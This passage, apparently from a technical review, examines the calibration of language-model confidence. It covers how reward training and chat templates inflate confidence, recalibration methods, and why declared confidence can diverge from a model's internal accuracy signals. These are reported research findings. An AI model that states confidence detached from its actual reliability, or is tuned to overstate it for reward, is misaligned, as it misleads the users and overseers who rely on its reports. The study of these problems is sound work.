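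| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
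| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what we would expect if its confidence were close to 1 on nearly every answer, right or wrong.

The template matters partly because it marks who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the tuned models whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". That probability averaged 16 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the ECE of this probability by about 0.10 without retraining.

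The type of further training appears to matter more than whether a model receives any. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, with added training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits the explanation based on scoring rules.

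The last column of the first table shows why rewarding right answers leads to overconfidence. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model that says "yes" with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The probability is now part of a strategy for earning rewards, and the best strategy is to always give the more likely answer.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked this change while training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems by rewarding right answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It got more problems right on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on those problems.

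Every correct response earns the same reward, so spreading the probability over several of them works as well as putting it all on one. They also offer a proof that the best strategy puts all of the probability on a single correct response, but that conclusion is too strong. The pressure toward overconfidence comes from questions where the model can't be sure which answer is right.

Benchmark grading adds to this pressure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the problem more broadly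 to developers training for what they measure and seldom measuring calibration.

### How written reasoning uses up the uncertainty

Reinforcement learning isn't the only reason for scores near 1 in reasoning models. For *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models before training them further. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses.

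They then replaced the reasoning before an answer with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in at least 92% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. When it produced the answer token, the model was mostly copying the conclusion of the text before it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these had a moderate score.

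The table shows what different kinds of training did to Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration term | 82.4% | 0.106 |

The supervised model answered immediately, while the others reasoned first, so part of the gap in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than from the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning.

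The calibration term in the last row applies only to the answer token. It pushes that token's probability toward 1 when the answer is right, and pushes all the options toward equal probability when the answer is wrong. The term reduced overconfidence, but its targets are still too high. With two options and answers that are right 80% of the time, the average target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so even a model that learned the rule perfectly would be overconfident by ten percentage points.

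### Rewarding calibration

A proper scoring rule can be part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write both an answer and a declared confidence c, and used this reward:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, and that maximum is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

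Log loss would not work in place of the squared term. If the model gave an answer with a 30% chance of being right and declared 30% confidence, its expected reward would be 0.3 − 0.611, or −0.311. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and declaring a confidence of 0. Pretraining avoids this problem because the text determines the right token, so the model can't choose which answer to be scored on.

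Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model was right 63.0% of the time and its declared confidence had an ECE of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone.

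After ordinary reinforcement learning, the answer's token probability was poorly calibrated on the original questions, with an ECE of 0.36, but it still ranked answers fairly well. Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the specially trained declared confidence. Training for correctness had badly distorted the level of the scores without destroying the information in their order.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* identifies a conflict between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence weakens its more confident responses, which are also the most likely to be right. The paper's method therefore rewards the tokens of the solution for correctness and the tokens of the declared confidence for calibration. On five mathematics tests, this cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 with about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement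 learning.

Both methods improve a number the model writes, so they don't directly help developers who read token probabilities. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the distribution of answers. It rewards correct responses and shapes how often sampled responses agree in meaning, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses differences in token-level confidence as the reward, with no human labels. It reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but such a reward could also reinforce confident mistakes.

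### Correcting the scores afterwards

Recalibration leaves the model alone and relabels its scores to match its record on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model answers 400 two-option questions, with 100 answers at each of four scores. The table shows two possible mappings.

| Original score | Share right | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
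| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.675 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.675 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling uses the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these answers, about 2.9. For two options, it divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the temperature, so a score of 0.99 goes from log-odds of 4.60 to 1.58, which is a probability of 0.83. Scaling all the scores this way reduces the average gap between score and success rate from 0.21 to 0.06. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their preference-trained model on three tests, so in that case post-training had acted much like lowering the temperature.

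Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Answers scored 0.95 were right less often than those scored 0.90, so it pools the two groups and gives both 0.675. It can fit more complicated patterns than a single temperature can, but with few answers it also fits chance variation.

Venn–Abers prediction adds a measure of how well the data support the new score. It fits isotonic regression twice for each new answer, first adding that answer to the data as wrong and then as right. For a new answer scored 0.99, the two results are 90/101 = 0.891 and 91/101 = 0.901. If only ten earlier answers had scored 0.99, and nine had been right, the results would be 0.818 and 0.909. The wider gap shows that the estimate is less certain. When a developer needs one number, the two results p₀ and p₁ combine as follows:

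p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This gives 0.892 in the first case and 0.833 in the second. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) applied the method to the "yes" and "no" scores of Llama 2 7B, fitting it on about 2,500 questions and testing it on about 10,000 others. Its probabilities were consistently better calibrated than those from temperature scaling.

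With two options, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing mapping, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the AUROC in the example stays at 0.65. Isotonic regression raises the AUROC to 0.66, but only because it ties two groups that were in the wrong order.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with real answers. When Gemma2-27b answered without examples in the prompt, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, lowered the ECE from 0.447 to 0.276. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which depends only on the ranking, stayed at 0.713.

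The fitted mapping is specific to a model and a kind of question. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. A mapping fitted to GPT-4 would therefore have overestimated GPT-3.5's accuracy at that probability by 38 percentage points.

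New kinds of questions cause the same problem. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found temperature scaling effective on the kind of data used to fit it. For unfamiliar data, they instead needed to train the model with deliberately less certain labels. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to estimate whether their reinforcement-trained model was right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the original kind of question and 0.24 on others. More flexible fitting doesn't solve this, since even the guarantee behind Venn–Abers prediction assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

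In the worked example, if the next batch of questions is harder and only 60% of the answers scored 0.99 are right, isotonic regression will still return 0.90 for them. That figure will be just as misleading if the model has memorized the answers to the questions used for fitting.

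## Why can a wrong answer get a high probability?

A model's probabilities depend on its training text and on the prompt, and either can make a false answer the most likely continuation. Recalibration can't separate such errors from right answers with the same probability. Low probabilities are ambiguous too, because some questions have several good answers that split the probability between them.

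### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, and more learning cannot remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Requests with several good answers, such as "Name a city in Australia", are similar. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

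A single next-token distribution can't separate the two, or show whether a confident answer is right:

| Probabilities | Question | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Will a fair coin land heads or tails? | Chance |
| 50/50 | Which of two obscure villages is larger? | Ignorance |
| 99/1 for Canberra | Is Canberra or Sydney the capital of Australia? | Knowledge |
| 99/1 for Sydney | Is Canberra or Sydney the capital of Australia? | A firmly learned mistake |

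In theory, comparing many models that fit the training data about equally well would help. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, where x is the question, y the answer and θ a model's parameters:

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. On the right, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is high when the models disagree.

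Suppose two models give heads a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. For the villages, one model gives the first village 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Their average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each model's entropy is only 0.06. The remaining 0.64 (after rounding) comes from their disagreement. This calculation requires more than one model.

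Comparing models doesn't catch every error either. If both models have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they agree and the mutual information is zero. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that disagreement between nominally independent models falls sharply as the models get larger.

The split between the two kinds of uncertainty has been called a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its input. For example, "Who is the president?" has many good answers until the user names a country and a date. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that scores which don't separate the two kinds perform much worse when questions are ambiguous. A low score may therefore mean only that the question was vague.

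Refusals can also get high probabilities. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to decline unanswerable questions output "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish these refusals from confident right answers.

### Falsehoods in the training text

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, so a falsehood that writers often repeat should get a high probability. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These models are very old, but researchers still use the questions to test confidence scores.

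Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, ranked answers from three downloadable models by the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA, and between 0.77 and 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary general-knowledge questions. We would expect this gap if misconceptions get high probabilities. However, TruthfulQA's answers are also more open-ended, which Zhou and colleagues suggest as the explanation, so misconceptions may account for only part of the gap.

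Training experiments give more direct evidence that false text changes what models do. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. In one test, the models played a game in which their choice of card depended on what they knew about capital cities. Training on the false documents shifted these choices toward the false answer, even for facts the models still got right when asked directly.

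Another test used a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. When the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24 and changed only the wording, the misleading wording alone made models assert that the arrests had happened. So a right answer to a direct question doesn't show that false training text had no effect.

Confident misconceptions are a particular problem for systems that look up information only when the model seems uncertain. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested such a system and found that wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones. But the two groups overlapped at an entropy of about 0.4, where the wrong answers included misconceptions such as popular misquotations. In these cases, the system skips a lookup that might have corrected the mistake.

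### Associations with frequent names

A false statement can get a high probability even if it never appears in the training text. For example, "Sydney" occurs near "Australia" so often that a model might give it a high probability as the capital. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared the names in ChatGPT's wrong answers with the correct names, and suggests that a model may give a wrong name a higher probability than the correct one simply because the wrong name is more popular.

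*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and separated wrong answers that came from a familiar association from other wrong answers.

| Result | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, from a familiar association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong in another way | 94% | 34% |

The model was right far more often about popular subjects, but familiar associations caused a larger share of its mistakes there: about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular. The model's internal representation of the subject was about as strong for these errors as for right answers, so a method that checks whether the model recognises the subject would probably miss them. The percentages don't measure how much probability the model gave these wrong answers.

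*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that frequent facts tend to displace less frequent ones in its answers. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the facts' relative popularity, so going from 10 times as popular to 100 times added as much to the error rate as going from equally popular to 10 times. The error rate also rose with model size.

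### Misleading text in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a misleading passage in the prompt. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages with plausible errors. The three models each answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with the misleading one. The researchers called a model mostly right on a question if more than 60% of its answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

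They then selected the questions that a model got mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. A useful uncertainty score should rise in these cases, since the passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Instead, all three models tended to become more certain, especially Gemma3-12B. Correct passages also made the models more certain, so a drop in uncertainty shows that a passage influenced the answer but not that the passage was true.

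The uncertainty score used the models' logits for only the most certain tokens in each response. This is a weakness because doubt about the answer would be easiest to see in the least certain tokens.

One of their examples shows the effect on individual tokens. When asked who the US president was, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Joe" a logit of 30.6 and the next-highest token 25.9. After a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave the first token of "Oliver" a logit of 45.3 and the next-highest token 32.0. Softmax over the five tokens listed in each case gives a probability of 0.98 for "Joe" and more than 0.9999 for the first token of "Oliver".

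A model can give a wrong answer a high probability when a passage in its prompt supports that answer. Each token's probability depends on all the preceding text, and people often supply documents because they want the model to follow them, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction. The probability can reasonably reflect what the passage implies and still be useless for judging whether the passage is true.

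### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give a confident wrong answer to a question they answer correctly under another prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They first selected questions that a model got right in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. When the new answer was wrong, they measured the probability of its first token.

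With the child's introduction, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base model Mistral-7B had a probability of 0.5 or higher. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher, which fits the finding that post-training tends to make models overconfident.

*HACK*, a larger study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found that these errors don't require strange prompts. When the prompt changed, models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. In one case, an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

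Under natural prompts, between 9% and 43% of such errors were high-certainty errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Multiplying this by the error rate for natural prompts suggests that high-certainty errors affected very roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions a model knew. The threshold for "high certainty" could also be low. The researchers used the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which was only 0.5 for the base Mistral model in the earlier paper.

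High-certainty errors were more consistent across prompts than other errors. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for equally large random sets of errors. Simhi and colleagues conclude that these errors aren't just noise. This seems right, but some extra consistency is unsurprising because a small change of wording is less likely to overturn a high-probability answer.

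To test whether the models had the missing knowledge, the researchers also shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never got right. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, but most errors in both remained.

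Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) used a much looser test of whether a model can answer a question. They retried questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, using paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. In the remaining cases, the model was never right but sometimes expressed uncertainty.

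The table shows how common each type was, and how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the confident errors.

| | Instructions only ask for an answer | One instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusions, share of errors | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulations, share of errors | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty, share of errors | 2% | 32% |
| Semantic illusions missed | 36% | 36% |
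| Confabulations missed | 34% | 50% |

Letting models answer "I don't know" revealed most of the persistent errors that came from ignorance, which is encouraging because it takes almost no effort. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, but these were only 4% of all errors, and the detectors differed greatly from one another.

A semantic illusion isn't strong evidence that the model knows the answer. Gemma answered the typical question in this group correctly on only 17% of its paraphrases, and Llama on only 13%. A model that guesses with a 20% chance of success has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. Kim and colleagues warn that trying more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

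### Estimating the model's ignorance

Several methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty in a single model. One uses the size of the logits, which softmax discards. If two answers both have logits of 1, or both have logits of 20, their probabilities are 50/50 in either case. The method LogTokU treats large logits as evidence for an answer and calculates epistemic uncertainty from the K highest logits aₖ:

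epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

For two answers, this gives 0.5 when both logits are 1 and 0.05 when both are 20. The low value would mean that the model has plenty of evidence for both answers, as when a question has two good ones. But adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the log loss, so pretraining does not directly train the overall size of the logits to reflect evidence.

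The results are correspondingly mixed. LogTokU combines this value with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. When Zhou and colleagues compared it with the average log-probability on three models and three datasets, LogTokU had the higher AUROC in only three of the nine combinations. For Gemma3-12B, it raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.545 to 0.790 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 0.806 to 0.611. The same formula for epistemic uncertainty produced the falling values in the experiment with misleading passages.

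Another approach uses gradients, which show how each of a model's parameters would have to change to reduce a loss. The simplest measure, the gradient's size when the model treats its own answer as correct, shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how many independent directions the gradient covers, relative to the model's internal activations. They calculate this ratio at every layer and train a small classifier on the results to predict whether the model can answer the question.

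They tested three models on six datasets of factual, multiple-choice and mathematics questions. The version that uses the model's response had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.96. It beat entropy in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and beat a classifier trained on internal activations in 16. An untrained method from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates whether a model can answer a question before it generates a response. That method had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.76 in the same test.

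This is the strongest result of the three approaches, but the comparison with entropy is uneven because GRADE learns from graded answers. Its labels also record only whether the model usually gets a question right, so a firmly learned falsehood and a lack of any knowledge both count as a knowledge gap. Predicting errors therefore doesn't show that the classifier measures ignorance. The main results also don't report how well it detects errors with high token probabilities, where a replacement for those probabilities would be most useful.

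Repeated prompting tests how easily a model's answer changes. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts this method to code. It adds one of the model's responses to the prompt, asks for another, and groups programs that do the same thing. It then uses the model's probabilities to calculate the mutual information between successive responses, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

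Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If seeing one answer in the prompt doesn't change the probabilities for its next answer, the mutual information between the two answers is zero, which suggests that both are acceptable. If the model repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats, which suggests that it doesn't know the answer.

This method can separate the two explanations for a 50/50 split, but it does little to detect a confident mistake. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the model's answers, which is only 0.06 nats when one of two answers has a probability of 0.99. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 of being the capital of Australia would therefore get almost the same low estimate of ignorance as one that gives Canberra that probability.

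## Do other ways of measuring confidence do better?

Developers can measure confidence without using an answer's token probabilities, and they have to when a model returns only text, as many new commercial models do. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. With more access, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "yes". They can also train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between reading the text and choosing a token. Some methods estimate confidence before the model answers the question.

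| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities | None |
| Declared confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement across samples | Text only, and a way to match answers | Several complete answers |
| Probability of "true" | Log-probabilities | One short extra query |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals and graded answers | Very little after training |
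| Query-level score | The model's internals | One pass over the question, before any answer |

No method wins everywhere. Token probabilities usually rank short answers better than declared confidence does, and trained classifiers often do better than both.

### Declared confidence

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify each overnight news item as good (A) or bad (B) for the share price and then to state its confidence between 0 and 1. Stated and inner confidence ranked the news in a mostly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But trading only on news with high stated confidence did not earn a higher average return than trading on all the news, and its Sharpe ratio was significantly lower.

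The declared numbers were also coarse. More than 35% of them were exactly 0.8, and nearly all had a single decimal place, although the prompt didn't ask for any format. The model writes a number the same way it writes a word, by choosing a likely token, and some numbers are much more likely than others. When Chen and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o gave 7 a probability of 81%.

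A confidence number that the model writes after its answer also depends on which answer it sampled. Inner confidence comes from p(answer | prompt), which the model calculates before sampling. The sampled letter then becomes part of the context, so the written number comes from p(number | letter, prompt) and can change if the model samples "B" instead of "A".

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on 500 news items for which GPT-4o's probability of "A" was between 0.4 and 0.6. They ran each item 100 times at a temperature of 1, so both letters came up often, and compared the declared confidence within each item. It was 0.034 higher on average when the letter was "A", about a third of its standard deviation in the full sample.

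They argue that the model's uncertainty should depend only on the news and not on the letter drawn. This is too strict for a score that describes one answer. If "A" has a probability of 0.55, a good score would be 0.55 after "A" and 0.45 after "B". The stronger evidence of bias comes from the items where "A" had a probability of 0.5 or less. Confidence should have been lower after "A" on these items, but it was 0.022 higher. Because "A" always meant good news, we can't tell from this experiment whether the model favours the letter or is more confident about good news. Repeating it with the labels swapped would show which it is.

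### What goes into the declared number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated at what point a model forms the confidence it states. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions. The model seems to assess its answer at the line break right after the answer, before it reaches the request for a confidence rating, and to retrieve that assessment later.

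To test this, they copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence the model stated for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they blocked the position that produces the rating from using information directly from the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break instead changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, possibly because the information could reach the rating through the tokens in between.

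Stated confidence reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of its variation, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the extra information isn't necessarily about correctness, and could include biases like the one toward "A". On the same questions, stated confidence was slightly worse than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

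A model's activations can also contain information about correctness that its stated confidence barely reflects. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

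Miao and Ungar conclude that accuracy and stated confidence are largely detached inside the model, but perpendicular probe weights alone don't prove this. If one probe reads only the first activation and the other reads only the second, their weights are perpendicular. Their scores will still agree perfectly if the two activations always rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference in activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The two pointed in somewhat similar directions when the model only rated its confidence, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar therefore ask for the rating in a separate run and adjust the model's activations until the stated number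 matches the probe's estimate. They report that this improves calibration four to seven times. The method requires access to the activations, and a developer with that access could use the probe's estimate directly.

### Why comparisons disagree

Studies that compare declared confidence with token probabilities have reached opposite conclusions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result can depend on the prompt used to calculate the answer's token probabilities. They asked five downloadable models short questions from four datasets. Each model wrote a guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the guess fixed and calculated its length-normalised probability after different prompts.

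| Score for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Declared confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Declared confidence ranks answers better than the token score after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Without it, a chatbot is likely to begin with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if the model would give the same answer in other words. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

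The original prompt is the right choice for a model scoring its own answer, so these results favour token probabilities for ranking. The choice of prompt mattered much less for multiple-choice questions, where it never changed which score had the higher AUROC.

Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers the models had not written. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Replacing an accepted alternative spelling of a correct answer with the dataset's main one raised confidence by 0.114. Declared confidence is therefore a weak way to check answers from another source.

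Token probabilities don't always do better than a model's declared confidence. Dang and colleagues tested seven models on questions about images. On three general benchmarks, token probability had a higher AUROC than declared confidence for every model, but the declared confidence of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini was better calibrated on all three.

On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional and academic subjects, declared confidence ranked answers better than token probability did for at least four of the five downloadable models. For InternVL2.5-4B, the AUROC was 0.777 for declared confidence and 0.316 for token probability. A value so far below 0.5 means that wrong answers usually had higher probabilities than right ones. Such an odd result suggests that the program may have misread some option labels, so the size of the gap may be unreliable.

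### Agreement across samples

Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the model's main answer. It works with any model that returns text, but sampling several answers multiplies the compute needed. Chen and colleagues add that agreement is noisy and depends on the sampling temperature.

For short factual answers, another way of measuring confidence may add little to the first token's probabilities. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Their first-token score is 1 − H/ln 100, where H is the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the first meaningful position of the answer. The score is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly across the 100.

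| Score | Average AUROC | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 0.820 | 1 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.793 | 11 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.791 | 11 |
| Declared confidence | 0.700 | 1 |

The first-token score did significantly better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the other three showed no significant difference. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Agreement in meaning may do worse partly because ten samples allow only eleven different scores, which leaves many answers tied. Declared confidence scored highest in one combination, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but only by 0.774 to 0.772.

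Agreement between runs should be more useful with reasoning models, because different runs may reach different conclusions while the answer token's probability is close to 1 in each. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared agreement with declared confidence, but not with token probabilities, for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With several runs, its declared score is the average declared confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. Its combined score is the unweighted average of the declared score and the share of runs that gave that answer.

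| Subject | Declared, 1 run | Declared, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

(All values are AUROCs.)

On average, two runs scored by both agreement and stated confidence beat eight runs scored by either one alone. Two runs can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone gives most questions the same score, and the stated confidences can separate them. For a reasoning model that returns only text, running the question twice and asking for a confidence each time looks like the best trade-off between compute and the quality of the confidence measure.

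Declared confidence beat agreement on average but not on every task. With eight runs, agreement scored higher on law questions (0.668 to 0.594) and on the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 to 0.817). The AIME result comes from only 60 problems, so its margin of error is several points.

Semantic entropy also requires extra computation, which researchers have tried to reduce. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian method of estimating it that needs 41% fewer sampled answers on average for the same performance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are designed to give a similar signal with less computation.

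Estimates that take less compute still miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy also doesn't show why the model is uncertain, for example whether it lacks the knowledge or failed to use it.

### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True), as Kadavath and colleagues call it, is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it judges a proposed answer. This score depends less on the answer's wording than sequence probability does, because it comes from a single token.

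*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with length-normalised log-likelihood on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. For the small model Phi-2, P(True) reduced the ECE from 0.134 to 0.064 with one prompt and 0.080 with another. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it reduced the ECE only from 0.383 to 0.339 and 0.320, so its P(True) scores remained badly calibrated.

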